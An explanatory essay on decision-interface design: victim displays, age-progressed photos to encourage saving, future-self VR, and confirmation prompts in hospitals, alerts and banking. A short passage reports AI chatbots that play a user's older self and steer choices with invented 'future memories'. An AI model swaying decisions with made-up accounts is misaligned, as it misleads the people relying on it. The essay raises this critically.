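Designers also have to decide how many of the affected people to show. Suppose a manager is about to cancel a bus route that 340 people use. The screen could show one passenger, such as a woman who takes the bus to dialysis, or it could show the total number of passengers, 340.

The woman's face and story show that cancelling the route will hurt somebody, and how. They leave out the other 339 passengers, most of whom may have a car. Whoever picks the face can also strongly influence the decision, since a teenager on the way to the mall would make the same route look dispensable. People who are hard to photograph may never appear, as with the children in intensive care whose records often had no picture.

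The number includes everyone and lets the manager compare this route with one that carries 60 people. If each route were represented by one face, the two would look equally important. But a count doesn't distinguish a missed dialysis appointment from a ten-minute walk, and the manager can easily read 340 without picturing anyone. Psychologists call people's stronger response to a single identified person the identifiable victim effect, although they disagree about how large it is. Numbers can still affect people strongly, as the death tolls on Texas highway signs did, but a strong reaction doesn't guarantee a better decision.

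Showing a single face can mislead people. The cafeteria menu put one animal beside each meat dish, which suggests that a beef dish and a chicken dish require killing the same number of animals. A cow yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken, so a diner who felt sorry for the cow and switched to chicken would cause more animals to die. Few diners seem to have done this, since beef's share of sales barely changed. A count of animals killed per thousand meals would show the difference, but not how each animal had lived or the greenhouse gases from beef.

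Showing both the face and the count would fill some of these gaps but make the screen busier. The bus company could test whether this is worthwhile by randomly showing managers the face, the count, both or neither, then comparing which routes they cancel and how many passengers are left without another way to travel.

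## Pictures of one's older self

Someone who saves nothing at 25 mostly hurts their own older self, who may not feel the effects until about 70. Some psychologists think this is similar to hurting other people, as a manager does by cancelling a bus route, because many people treat their older self as somebody else. If so, a picture of that older self could work as a victim-salient display in which the user is also the victim. The picture is also a simple consequence preview, since it shows who will live with the result of today's choice.

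### Why people might neglect their older self

*Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) cites the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Thomas Schelling for the idea that people may fail to identify with their future selves because they lack belief or imagination. Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking although he knows that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. The boy hardly cares, and his attitude to his future self is in some ways like his attitude to other people. To someone who thinks this way, paying into a pension feels like giving money to a stranger. Parfit also compares future selves to future generations, who can't vote or defend themselves against what people do now.

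Economists often describe such impatience with the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where V is what a future amount A is worth to someone today, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the person is. Someone with a k of 0.1 per year would value $80,000 in 35 years at about $17,800 now, while someone with a k of 0.5 would value it at about $4,300. If a picture makes people feel closer to their older self, they should become more willing to wait for a larger sum.

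People who feel close to their future self tend to have more savings. UCLA Anderson Review's *Wealth Building Behavioral Trait Holds Up in Large-Scale Study* describes a survey of nearly 6,400 Americans who rated this closeness from 0 to 100. Those well above the average were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have over $1,000 saved. But having savings may make old age more pleasant to think about, so it takes an experiment to find out whether closeness leads to saving.

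### The mirror and the slider

In the first of Hershfield's experiments, 50 people aged about 20 put on a virtual reality headset and looked into a virtual mirror. Half saw a computer model of their present face, and the others saw a model of their face aged to about 70, with gray hair. The face moved when they moved, and they watched it for 60 to 75 seconds before answering a few personal questions from another person in the virtual room. After taking off the headset, they imagined receiving an unexpected $1,000 and divided it among a gift for someone special, a retirement fund, a fun occasion and a checking account.

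Those who had seen their aged face put an average of $172 in hypothetical money into the retirement fund, compared with $80 for the others. The reported p-value of 0.035 is one-tailed, so it counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The more usual two-tailed value would be about 0.07, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Participants who have just watched themselves grow old may also guess why someone is asking about retirement. To prevent this in the second experiment, the experimenter pretended to be surprised that the session had ended early and offered participants supposedly unrelated surveys, which contained the real questions, to fill the rest of their paid hour. Everyone had seen an old face in the mirror, but for some it was another participant's, so a mere reminder of old age could not explain a difference between the groups.

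People who had seen their own aged face made more patient choices across three tasks. Only one task involved real money, and it paid participants a third of the amount in one randomly chosen answer, at most 75 days later. The choices about retirement were hypothetical. The study had only 21 participants, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

A third experiment replaced the headset with a web page. Participants moved a slider to put between 0 and 10 percent of their salary into a retirement fund. As they moved it, the page showed how much of their present income they would keep and how large their retirement income would be. A photograph of the participant, either at their present age or aged to about 65, changed its expression at the same time.

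| Photograph | Slider moves toward spending now | Slider moves toward saving |
|---|---|---|
| Present face | Happier | Sadder |
| Aged face | Sadder | Happier |

According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *A New Way To Encourage People to Save More for Retirement*, people who saw their aged face were more likely to save than people who saw their present face. Both groups had the same figures, so the difference was motivational. But each group's face also smiled at one answer. The aged face may have encouraged saving, the present face may have discouraged it, or both, and comparing only two groups can't show which. Hershfield and colleagues say they gave the faces emotions to exert a "nudge".

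The Money and Pensions Service, a British public body, points out that the samples were very small and that the experiments may have worked partly because they were more entertaining than ordinary advice. Hershfield told the Russell Sage Foundation that the research showed "hypothetically that this could work".

### Nearly 50,000 savers in Mexico

The largest test of aged photographs took place in August 2018. In *Saving for retirement*, Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) randomly split 48,853 customers of a Mexican retirement fund into two groups. Over the month, one group received eight invitations to take a selfie and see how they might look in about 20 years. Below the aged picture was a question about how much they wanted to save so that this person could live well. The control group received ordinary reminders to save, at the same times and through the same channels.

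In the control group, 355 people (1.5 percent) made a one-time contribution, compared with 412 (1.7 percent) in the group invited to take selfies. Robalino and colleagues describe this as a 16 percent increase, which amounts to 57 more people, or about one for every 430 invited. Only 28 percent of those invited took a selfie. If all the extra contributors were among them, seeing the picture persuaded about one viewer in 120.

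Even that small effect is uncertain. Before the trial, the researchers registered two main outcomes, signing up for recurring deposits and making any voluntary contribution. The invitations had no significant effect on either. The researchers added one-time contributions as an outcome later, because they realized they had forgotten to plan a separate analysis of them. They warn that testing many outcomes raises the odds of a chance finding.

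The selfie group contributed 588,552 pesos more in total, or about 24 pesos (a little over a dollar) per person invited. Robalino and colleagues forecast that a national rollout would produce 470 pesos of savings for each peso spent. The forecast excludes the cost of building the filter and sending text messages, although texts led to 40 percent of first visits to the selfie page. In the trial itself, the filter and its web page cost 139,490 pesos, so each peso spent brought in at most about four. The extra contributions were also the savers' own money, and some people may have saved less elsewhere.

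The trial can't show that sympathy for the older self caused the extra contributions. An invitation to see your own face in old age is more intriguing than a reminder to save, so it may have raised contributions just by getting people to pay attention to their pension.

### Stories, texts and second thoughts

Hershfield's group got a much larger difference in another experiment in Mexico, without pictures. Shah's *Trying to save for retirement?* describes how a bank's sales staff used a tablet app when they met customers. In one version, customers answered questions about their future lives, and the app turned their answers into a short personal story. Of these customers, 4.45 percent signed up for recurring deposits, compared with 0.11 percent of those whom staff only asked whether they would like to save. That is about one extra sign-up for every 23 customers.

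Some of the increase may come from customers spending longer with a salesperson. But another version of the app, which also asked about the customer's past, raised sign-ups to only 1.33 percent, so the content of the exercise seems to matter too. Shah suggests that remembering hard times can make people want to enjoy the present, and mentions two participants who recalled feeling liberated after leaving bad relationships. Nobody yet knew whether the customers who signed up would keep paying.

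A simpler approach is to ask people to start in the future and think back to the present. UCLA Anderson Review reports that people who imagined themselves in 2027 and thought back to 2021 rated their selves in those two years as more similar (3.75 out of 7) than people who thought forward from 2021 did (3.15). The researchers then tested the idea in text messages to more than 6,500 clients of a Swedish savings app. Across this and another large experiment, thinking back from the future had a small positive effect on saving.

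In *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings*, Kausel, Reyes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 415 customers of an investment firm to see no mention of their future self, a text about it, or the same text with a digitally aged picture of themselves. Making the future self more vivid increased customers' intentions to save for retirement but had only a modest, short-term effect on how much they invested. Measuring only intentions would therefore have considerably overstated how well the design worked.

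Seeing an aged picture of oneself can also make the future self feel more distant. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, showed 203 workers in Hong Kong either an aged or a current photograph of themselves. The aged photographs caused more negative feelings toward the future self, and people with more of those feelings tended to feel less close to it. Hershfield's virtual mirror had not noticeably worsened anyone's mood, but his participants were students of about 20, while the workers had an average age of 41. Aged pictures may be less upsetting when old age is further away.

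### A message about responsibility

The philosopher Jennifer Whiting pointed out a weakness in Parfit's argument. Thinking of your future self as another person doesn't have to mean caring less about them, since people often make sacrifices for their friends. In *You Owe It to Yourself*, Bryan and Hershfield (2012) used this idea in a simpler design, a written message. They asked 185 Stanford University staff how close they felt to their retired selves, then gave them one of two appeals to save more. One was based on their long-term interest, and the other on their responsibility to a future self who was "completely dependent on you".

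The researchers obtained the staff's actual saving rates from the university at least two weeks later. Overall, neither message did significantly better. Among people who felt close to their future self, however, the responsibility message led to a predicted increase of 0.97 percentage points of salary, compared with 0.12 for the self-interest message. Among people who felt distant, the messages did not differ in effect.

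On the $45,485 salary that Bryan and Hershfield use as an example, the gap of 0.85 points is worth about $387 a year. They calculate that it would give a 30-year-old an extra $68,797 by the age of 65, but this assumes that an increase measured after a few weeks lasts for 35 years. (It also counts the employer's matching contributions and 5 percent annual returns.)

The responsibility message makes sense to try first because it needs no camera, software or willingness to look at an aged picture of oneself. But it worked only for people who already felt close to their older self. The picture is meant to create that closeness, so the two could complement each other. The selfie page in Mexico combined them by asking people to provide for the person in the photograph. A trial could randomly assign savers to the picture, the message, both or neither, and follow their accounts for at least a year.

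### Cheating, delinquency and crime

The criminologist Jean-Louis van Gelder has applied the same idea to behavior that can harm other people. Offenders often choose an immediate reward despite later consequences, so a vivid future self might restrain them. In one of his early experiments, students who saw their aged face in a virtual mirror were less likely to cheat afterwards than students who saw their present face. *Looking Back From the Future* summarizes another, in which high-school students received daily messages from a social media account with their own aged face as its profile picture and later reported less delinquency. That result depends on the students reporting their offenses honestly, and after hearing from their older self every day, they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find.

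In *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior* (2022), Van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues worked with 24 convicted men whose average age was about 24. Each man alternated between the virtual bodies of his present self and a self ten years older. As his older self, he sorted his current habits into helpful and harmful and recorded some advice. He then returned to his younger body and listened to the advice.

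A week later, the 21 men still taking part reported an average of 2.8 self-defeating behaviors, down from 3.3. Despite the paper's title, the decline was not statistically significant, even by a one-tailed test (p = 0.07). The experiment had no randomized control group. The researchers separately followed 23 offenders who did not use virtual reality, and their average barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.13. But those men reported fewer such behaviors to begin with, so regression to the mean could explain the larger drop in the virtual reality group.

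The only individual behaviors that clearly declined were drinking alcohol (from 11 men to 6) and spending more than intended (from 15 to 11). Both mainly harm the person who does them. The men also saw fewer opportunities ahead of them a week after the session than immediately after it. Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that facing the results of past choices may be necessary for change, but it may also just discourage a young man with a criminal record.

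*Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomized trial with less encouraging results. The trial assigned 321 first-year Dutch students to one of three groups, all of which set personal goals. One group also used a smartphone app for three weeks to interact with an avatar of themselves ten years older. Another had three virtual reality sessions in which they interviewed their older self and answered as that self. The control group only set goals.

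Both programs made students' future selves more vivid and made students feel closer to them, by 0.35 to 0.49 standard deviations compared with the control group. Neither program affected impulsiveness or grades, or reduced self-defeating behaviors such as missing classes. The virtual reality group made more progress on weekly goals, but a researcher also met with those students every week to check their goals, and they did no better on their monthly goal.

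Van Gelder and colleagues write that the gains in future self-identification "slightly decreased" over the next six months, but their estimates suggest that between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gains in vividness and closeness had disappeared by then. The share of users who opened the app every day fell even sooner, from 41 percent in the first week to 17 percent in the third.

Nearly nine in ten of these students were women, and almost all studied psychology or education, so there may not have been much misconduct to reduce. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit for offenders. But it shows that people can feel closer to their future self for several weeks without behaving any better toward it. It is also much stronger evidence than the experiment with 24 men.

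### Talking to a simulated older self

Language models now let people talk with the picture. *Future You* (2024) describes a website where users chat with an AI-generated version of their older self. Chatting lowered users' anxiety and made them feel more connected to their future. A later paper with the same main title, *Future You* (2025), compared text, voice and an animated avatar. It found that the format mattered less than the quality of the model and how well it fitted the user.

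The retirement slider's percentages came from a financial model that included inflation, Social Security and the employer's contributions, and somebody could check them. A chatbot's account of the user's later life is fiction, however plausible. This matters more if the user is about to make a decision than if the goal is to calm them down.

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) used the technique for such decisions. The system animated an aged portrait of the participant, cloned their voice and used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about how the past 30 years had gone. Someone thinking of becoming a doctor might meet an older self in a lab coat in front of a clinic. Participants talked for at least seven minutes and could ask about regrets, relationships and job satisfaction.

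The AI answered from "future memories" that it had generated beforehand. If these memories describe a contented doctor and a lonely musician, the participant may choose medicine because of a detail that the software made up. Some participants spoke to two or three future selves, which prevents them from hearing only one avatar's case for a career but doesn't make any of the invented futures more accurate.

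*Future You* (2025) also found that the AI's persuasiveness was strongly associated with how much users benefited, and the paper warns designers to protect people's own reflection from the software's influence. These conversations are too new for anyone to have followed participants long enough to learn whether they live differently. The results with aged photographs are a reason not to assume that feeling more connected to one's older self will lead to better choices.

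### From oneself to strangers

The protocol for van Gelder's 2026 trial, *A future orientation intervention delivered through a smartphone application and virtual reality*, compares neglecting our future selves to neglecting the effects of our decisions on other people when we don't imagine them. If the comparison holds, and a display can make people kinder to their older selves, a similar display should be able to make them kinder to strangers.

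An aged photograph can remind savers that they will one day be that older person and own whatever is in the account, even if it doesn't feel that way at 20. A picture of a stranger can't appeal to self-interest in this way and has to rely on sympathy or a sense of duty, so it may not work as well.

The findings on cheating and delinquency don't settle the question, because an offense often harms both the victim and the offender's own future. A teenager who pictures himself at 30 may stop shoplifting because he doesn't want a criminal record, without thinking about the shopkeeper. In that case, the picture would do little to prevent harm that nobody can trace to the person who caused it, such as an anonymous insult. Researchers could test this by showing people their aged faces and then giving them a chance to take money from a stranger, with half of them certain that nobody would find out.

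Some evidence suggests that concern can spread beyond the self. In *Imagining the Future Aged Self Reduces Ageism*, participants looked at an aged image of themselves and wrote about their life in old age. This reduced prejudice against older people, apparently because participants saw more overlap between themselves and others. But most of us expect to grow old, and the effect may not extend to groups we don't expect to join, such as Afghan farmers for a drone pilot or pigs for a diner.

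Bryan and Hershfield found that an appeal to responsibility worked only on people who already felt close to the person they were supposed to help. This may limit similar appeals on behalf of strangers. People usually feel some attachment to their own future, which a designer can build on, but many feel none to the strangers they harm.

The slider would probably work better in other interfaces than the aged face would. A landlord setting next year's rent could move a similar slider and see what share of the tenant's income would be left after paying it. The landlord might not know that figure, and could change the rent after seeing it. The figure is also easier to check for accuracy than a picture of a face 45 years from now, as is a preview of which files a program is about to delete.

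A photograph of the tenant that frowns as the rent goes up would put pressure on the landlord, just as the aged face put pressure on savers. Pressure on the landlord is easier to defend, because the tenant pays the higher rent but doesn't control the slider. Savers are mostly choosing between having their own money now and having it later, and they may have good reasons to need it now. Robalino and colleagues acknowledge that even a small contribution is a considerable burden for many Mexican workers on low incomes. The retirement page would show the same sad face to someone who kept the money for this month's food as to someone who spent it on a party.

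## Confirmation steps before dangerous actions

A confirmation step is harder to ignore than a display of consequences, because the action doesn't go through until the user does something more. A landlord can see on a slider what a new rent would do to the tenant and still raise it without pausing. But the extra step takes time on every occasion, including the great majority when the user was right. A designer therefore needs to know how many mistakes the step prevents and how much harm each would have done. Hospitals have the best data on both, because they can count wrong-patient orders automatically with the retract-and-reorder measure.

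### From one click to a second person

The least demanding confirmation step is a dialog box with a button. The user has to click the button but doesn't have to read the text, so someone who has seen the box a hundred times can dismiss it by remembering where the button is.

A forced delay disables the confirm button for a few seconds. Users can still ignore the warning, but they gain nothing by clicking fast, and it is the obvious thing to look at while they wait.

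Retyping requires users to type a detail of the target, such as a patient's initials or the name of the database they are about to delete. The software continues only if the detail matches, so it can catch a mistake the user hasn't noticed. Suppose a doctor means to order a drug for Maria Lopez but has David Chen's record open. The software stops her if she types "ML" from memory, but not if she copies "DC" from the top of the screen.

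Requiring a second person to approve an action takes up two people's time and can delay an urgent action until a colleague is free. It prevents a mistake only if the second person knows or notices something that the first did not.

### Clicking, waiting and retyping in hospitals

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) report a randomized trial that compared clicking to confirm a patient's details with typing them in. The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 clinicians between December 2010 and June 2011. Columbia University describes three groups. The first ordered as usual. The second saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to enter the patient's initials, sex and age to reach the order screen.

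The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent (odds ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Retyping reduced them by 40 percent (odds ratio 0.60, confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71). The two intervals don't overlap, so retyping was clearly better than clicking. The click's interval almost reaches 1, so its real effect could be very small. Columbia University gives 41 percent for retyping, and rounding could explain the difference.

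Both steps may have reduced real errors by more than these figures. Only about 76 percent of retract-and-reorder events are wrong-patient orders, and an identity check should not affect the rest. If the number of other events stayed the same, retyping reduced real errors by about 52 percent (0.40 ÷ 0.76) and the click reduced them by about 21 percent.

Retyping takes longer than clicking, makes people look for particular facts, and lets the software detect a mismatch. The trial can't show which of these differences mattered most. Another group that had to wait as long as retyping takes, without typing anything, would have helped separate the effect of the delay from the other two.

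The nearest thing to such a group is in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015), which tested a forced delay in five New York City emergency departments with a combined 250,000 or so visits a year. At the start of each ordering session, a box showed the patient's full name, date of birth and record number, according to The Hospitalist. Doctors could not close it for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 percent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch.

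Green and colleagues did not assign the delay at random, but the reduction persisted when they used inpatients as a parallel comparison group, so a general improvement across the hospitals is an unlikely explanation. The 30 percent reduction falls between the reductions for clicking and retyping, which fits the idea that more effort prevents more errors. That ranking is tentative because it combines two studies with different hospitals, software and methods.

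Doctors kept the box open for an average of 4.2 seconds, only 1.7 seconds longer than they had to. The standard deviation was 4.0 seconds, so a few long views must have pulled the average up, and many doctors probably closed the box almost as soon as they could. Doctors who reported that they had the wrong patient kept it open for 4.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 for the others. This may be because careful readers catch more errors, or just because it takes a moment to realize that something is wrong.

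### How retyping can turn into copying

A hospital in the Bronx tried a shorter version of retyping in its emergency department. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes how clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. They could correct a typing error after one wrong entry, but a second wrong entry blocked them from continuing. Retract-and-reorder events fell from an average of 6.125 to 4 a week over the eight-week pilot, a 35 percent decrease.

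That is weak evidence by itself. If the earlier average also came from eight weeks, the comparison is between 49 events and 32, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 17. The department's share of all such events in the health system also fell, from 37 to 19 percent. Given the weekly averages, events elsewhere must have risen from roughly 10 a week to 17. Either something was raising the number of events across the whole system, in which case the check was more effective than the 35 percent drop suggests, or the counts vary a lot by chance.

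The Bronx team's account better explains how errors still got through. The box covered about three-quarters of the screen and left the top of the patient's record visible. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* points out that a clinician could copy the initials and birth year from there. Those details always match, because they belong to whichever record is open. Hiding the top of the record until the clinician has finished typing would be an easy improvement, although clinicians who don't know the patient's birth year would have to spend time looking it up.

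Barcode checks in hospitals have the same problem. Nurses scan a patient's wristband to confirm they are at the right bedside, but Weatherford and colleagues note that people sometimes scan a copy of the wristband away from the patient. The software then records a successful check even though nobody has checked the patient.

The detail a user enters also has to distinguish the target from whatever they might confuse it with. Newborns called Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson could have the same initials, sex and age, so entering all three would not reveal a mix-up. Weatherford and colleagues also mention a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient scheduled for surgery, an error that retyping the name would not have prevented. Columbia University reports that federal safety guidance, drawing on Adelman's trial, recommends that clinicians enter the patient's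 initials before signing an order. Entering only initials is quicker than adding sex and age, but it gives the software less to compare.

Software that can block users can also block them by mistake. During testing in the Bronx, a fault prevented clinicians who had once misidentified a patient from ordering anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. In an emergency department, a lockout like that could do more harm than the error it was supposed to prevent. The team fixed the fault before the launch.

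### A restriction that made no difference

Clinicians often blame wrong-patient orders on having several records open at once. The Bronx team found that some errors began this way, and in 2016 the federal safety guide recommended limiting clinicians to one open record at a time.

A trial in New York then tested the restriction on 3,356 clinicians between October 2015 and April 2017. Half could open only one record at a time, and the others could open up to four. The trial detected no reduction in wrong-patient orders. Out of every 100,000 ordering sessions, 90.7 contained such an order in the restricted group and 88.0 in the unrestricted group (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20).

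Limiting clinicians to one open record may have shown no clear benefit partly because it changed so little. Clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2 percent of the sessions in which they placed orders. In emergency departments the figure was 34.5 percent, so the restriction must have changed how people worked there, yet the odds ratio was exactly 1.00. The confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.20 is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

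The restriction also differs from the steps that worked because it doesn't prompt doctors to check whose record is open. A doctor who can open only one record can still mistake it for another patient's. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians worked around such limits in risky ways, such as borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. The updated guide has dropped the recommendation. It took a randomized trial to show that the restriction, though plausible and supported by experts, added inconvenience without improving safety.

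### Questions with the same answer every time

Before the false missile alert, Hawaii's software showed officers the same "Are you sure" prompt whether they were sending a test or a live alert. Wiley describes officers using the same login for both and choosing from a single menu that held both sets of templates. Other agencies' software had separate login screens for tests, or used colors and watermarks to distinguish live alerts.

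Hawaii had also been running an unusually large number of surprise drills. The midnight shift had completed the same missile drill earlier that morning without incident. Each drill ended with a test message to a federal gateway, and officers were supposed to click yes when asked to confirm it. The same question appeared before a live alert, so the drills gave officers regular practice at answering yes to it.

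A confirmation prompt can change a sensible user's mind only if it looks different when the action is wrong. Suppose an officer who means to run a test thinks there is a 5 percent chance of having picked the live-alert template by mistake. If the confirmation box is identical for both templates, reading it carefully leaves that estimate at 5 percent. Seeing a red banner that appears only for live alerts would raise it to nearly 100 percent.

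Citibank made a similar mistake in August 2020 while handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but also sent them almost $900 million of its own money, which paid off the loan. According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling, the bank's loan software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to fill in three fields to divert the principal to an internal account, but they filled in only one.

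One person entered the payment, another checked it, and a more senior manager gave final approval. All three believed that setting a single field was enough to send the principal to an internal account, and the manager wrote that it was going to "wash", the name for that account. The software then displayed a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank", followed by "Do you want to continue?", but did not show the amount. Because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning fit both the payment the staff intended and the one they were about to make. A warning that read "$900 million will leave the bank" would have been hard to misunderstand.

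Some lenders gave the money back. Ten asset managers kept about $500 million, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). They argued that they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would make such an error. They were treating the bank's controls as evidence that the payment was deliberate. Furman sided with them in February 2021, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022 because the loan was not due for another three years.

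### When another approver helps

Hawaii responded to its false alert by requiring two officers to send an alert. The other officers in the control room had known that it was a drill, so the US communications regulator told the Senate Commerce Committee that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. This is probably right, provided that the second officer stopped to think about what the first was sending. Citibank's error, however, got past three people because the second and third had the same false belief about the software as the first.

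Adding approvers doesn't help catch errors that none of them can recognize. Suppose each approver catches 90 percent of the errors they are able to recognize. If they can recognize every error and their oversights are independent, one approver misses 10 percent of errors and three miss 0.1 percent (0.1³). But if 20 percent of errors come from a misunderstanding that everyone in the department shares, one approver misses 28 percent of all errors (the 20 percent nobody can recognize plus a tenth of the rest), and three miss just over 20 percent. The two extra approvers then reduce missed errors by less than a third, rather than by 99 percent, and further approvers would add almost nothing.

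A second person can be more useful if they see different information from the first. For example, one person could enter a payment while the other sees only the amount about to be sent and the amount that should be sent. The FCC's final report on the false missile alert in Hawaii recommends that more than one qualified person validate the content of a message, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. This is a better rule than asking two people to click yes, because someone who reads "this is not a drill" during a drill can object.

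Delay matters more in a missile warning than in a loan payment. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a minute spent looking for a colleague could lead to deaths if the threat were real. Requiring a second officer to confirm the warning is reasonable when one is already on duty in the same room. An agency with one person on the night shift would need other safeguards, such as a clear preview and separate software for tests.

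### Habituation

Even a well-written prompt becomes easier to ignore when people see it often. The best evidence for this comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) repeatedly showed people warnings on each day of a five-day working week while scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. Attention to the warnings declined over the week, although it partly recovered between days, when people didn't see them.

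The brain also processes a familiar picture with less effort, so a weaker brain response doesn't prove that people would behave less safely. The same researchers therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about what each app could do. By the end, they heeded the warnings substantially less, which makes it more likely that the weaker brain response measured in the scanner had practical consequences.

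In both experiments, some people saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, for instance by changing color or jiggling, and these lost much less of their effect. This is an easy fix, but it doesn't make a warning more informative. If Hawaii's box had appeared in a new color every day, an officer might have read the question more often and still learned nothing from it.

The delay in New York kept most of its benefit despite habituation. Two years after Green and colleagues introduced it, wrong-patient orders were 24.8 percent below their original level, compared with 30 percent at first. This is reassuring, although other changes in the departments over that time could have raised or lowered the figure.

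The early figure probably includes some habituation already. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the boxes took up an average of 2.1 minutes per shift, which is about 30 boxes at 4.2 seconds each. A doctor would have seen more than a hundred in the first week, while Green and colleagues measured the initial effect over months. By contrast, the clinicians in Adelman's trial averaged about 224 ordering sessions each over roughly seven months, or about one a day. To measure how quickly a prompt loses its effect, researchers would need to compare people by how many times they have seen it, not just by calendar date.

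*Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists’ Activities, and the Emergency Department*, a review of medication safety, notes that repeated warnings in ordering systems cause alert fatigue and lead staff to overlook messages. A doctor who has just dismissed three boxes about harmless drug interactions may dismiss the identity check too.

Designers can slow habituation by varying a prompt's appearance, and the overnight recovery suggests that showing it less often should help too. Retyping a patient's initials is harder to do by reflex, at least when copying is impossible, because even a bored clinician has to think of a particular patient to enter the right ones.

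### When a prompt is worth its cost

Each prompt costs something whether or not it prevents a mistake. A simple rule compares the two sides. A prompt pays when

p × s × H > c,

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *s* is the chance that the prompt stops a harmful action, *H* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of showing the prompt once. The left side is the average loss that one prompt prevents.

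Green and colleagues calculated that their delay used 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each retract-and-reorder event it prevented. At 4.2 seconds per box, that is about 1,290 boxes per event prevented, so *p* × *s* was about 1 in 1,290. If a doctor's time is worth $150 an hour, each box costs about 17.5 cents and preventing one event costs $225. The delay is worthwhile if the average event causes a loss of more than $225.

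It is hard to say whether it does. Clinicians catch retract-and-reorder errors within minutes, so most of these probably only waste a little time. The serious losses come from errors that nobody notices. Weatherford and colleagues describe a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because they had opened another patient's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order. The same prompt should stop some unnoticed errors too, but nobody knows how many of them there are for each noticed one. If there is one for every 50 noticed errors and it costs $20,000 on average, preventing a noticed error also avoids $400 of hidden losses, and the delay is worthwhile. If there is only one for every 200, the hidden losses come to $100 and the delay costs more than it saves.

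*Just a few seconds of your time* (Wears, 2015), a commentary published alongside the study, makes the objection in the rest of its title, "at least 130 million times a year". That is presumably the number of visits to American emergency departments. If each visit produced one 4.2-second box, the total would be about 152,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 76 doctors. At the rate that Green and colleagues found, the boxes would also prevent about 100,000 events a year. Both totals are large because there are so many visits, so neither shows whether the boxes are worth the time without an estimate of *H*.

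The rule can also be used to compare designs. Suppose one order session in 1,000 is wrong, time still costs $150 an hour, and the single click takes 1.5 seconds. According to the Bronx report, retyping added 6.6 seconds in Adelman's trial.

| Step | Chance of stopping an error (*s*) | Cost per prompt (*c*) | Pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 0.16 | 6 cents | $390 |
| Retyping | 0.40 | 28 cents | $690 |

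For a hospital that expects an average loss of $700, the click would be the better choice, even though retyping also passes the test and prevents more errors. Retyping prevents an extra 24 errors out of every 100 but costs an extra 21 cents each time, so it is the better choice only if the loss exceeds about $885. With practice, clinicians in the Bronx needed only 4.0 seconds to retype their shorter set of details, which would lower the threshold.

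Showing a patient's photograph in the banner adds almost no work per order, so it is justified almost regardless of how serious the potential harm is. Adding a prompt as well is justified only if it prevents enough of the errors that still occur with the photograph.

### Why rare errors make prompts weaker

In this rule, *s* depends partly on *p*. A prompt stops a mistake only if the user really looks at it and looking reveals the mistake, so *s* is the product of those two probabilities. Habituation lowers the probability that the user looks. Hawaii's question failed because looking at it didn't reveal the mistake.

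In the New York emergency departments, the study's figures imply about one wrong-patient session in 390. A doctor who sees 30 confirmation boxes a shift will have the wrong record open about once every 13 shifts. In the other 389 sessions, the doctor is right to confirm and continue, and gradually learns that reading the box is a waste of time.

Now suppose errors were ten times rarer and everything else stayed the same. The doctor would face a real error about once in 130 shifts, which for many people is most of a year, and preventing one would take 15 hours of doctors' time instead of 1.5. If seeing so many unnecessary prompts also reduced the chance that a prompt works from 0.30 to 0.10, the time would rise to 45 hours, or $6,750. The drop to 0.10 is a guess, but any drop makes the cost rise faster than *p* falls.

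Adding prompts also makes people more likely to dismiss the existing ones. If a hospital adds a weekly reminder to every order screen, staff spend a few seconds reading it and become more likely to dismiss the identity check. The real value of *c* includes that harm, which rarely falls on the department that added the prompt. When a tool asks users to approve each action of an AI agent, the same problem can appear within an afternoon.

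One solution is to show the box only when something looks wrong. Suppose the software could flag 5 percent of ordering sessions as unusual, such as an order of a psychiatric drug for a newborn, and that these sessions contained 60 percent of the errors. The chance of an error in a flagged session would be 12 times the overall rate, or about one in 32. If doctors took these rarer boxes more seriously and *s*, the share of errors prevented when a box appears, rose from 0.30 to 0.50, the hospital would prevent 30 percent of all errors (0.6 × 0.5), the same as before, with a twentieth of the boxes. Each prevented error would take about four and a half minutes of doctors' time.

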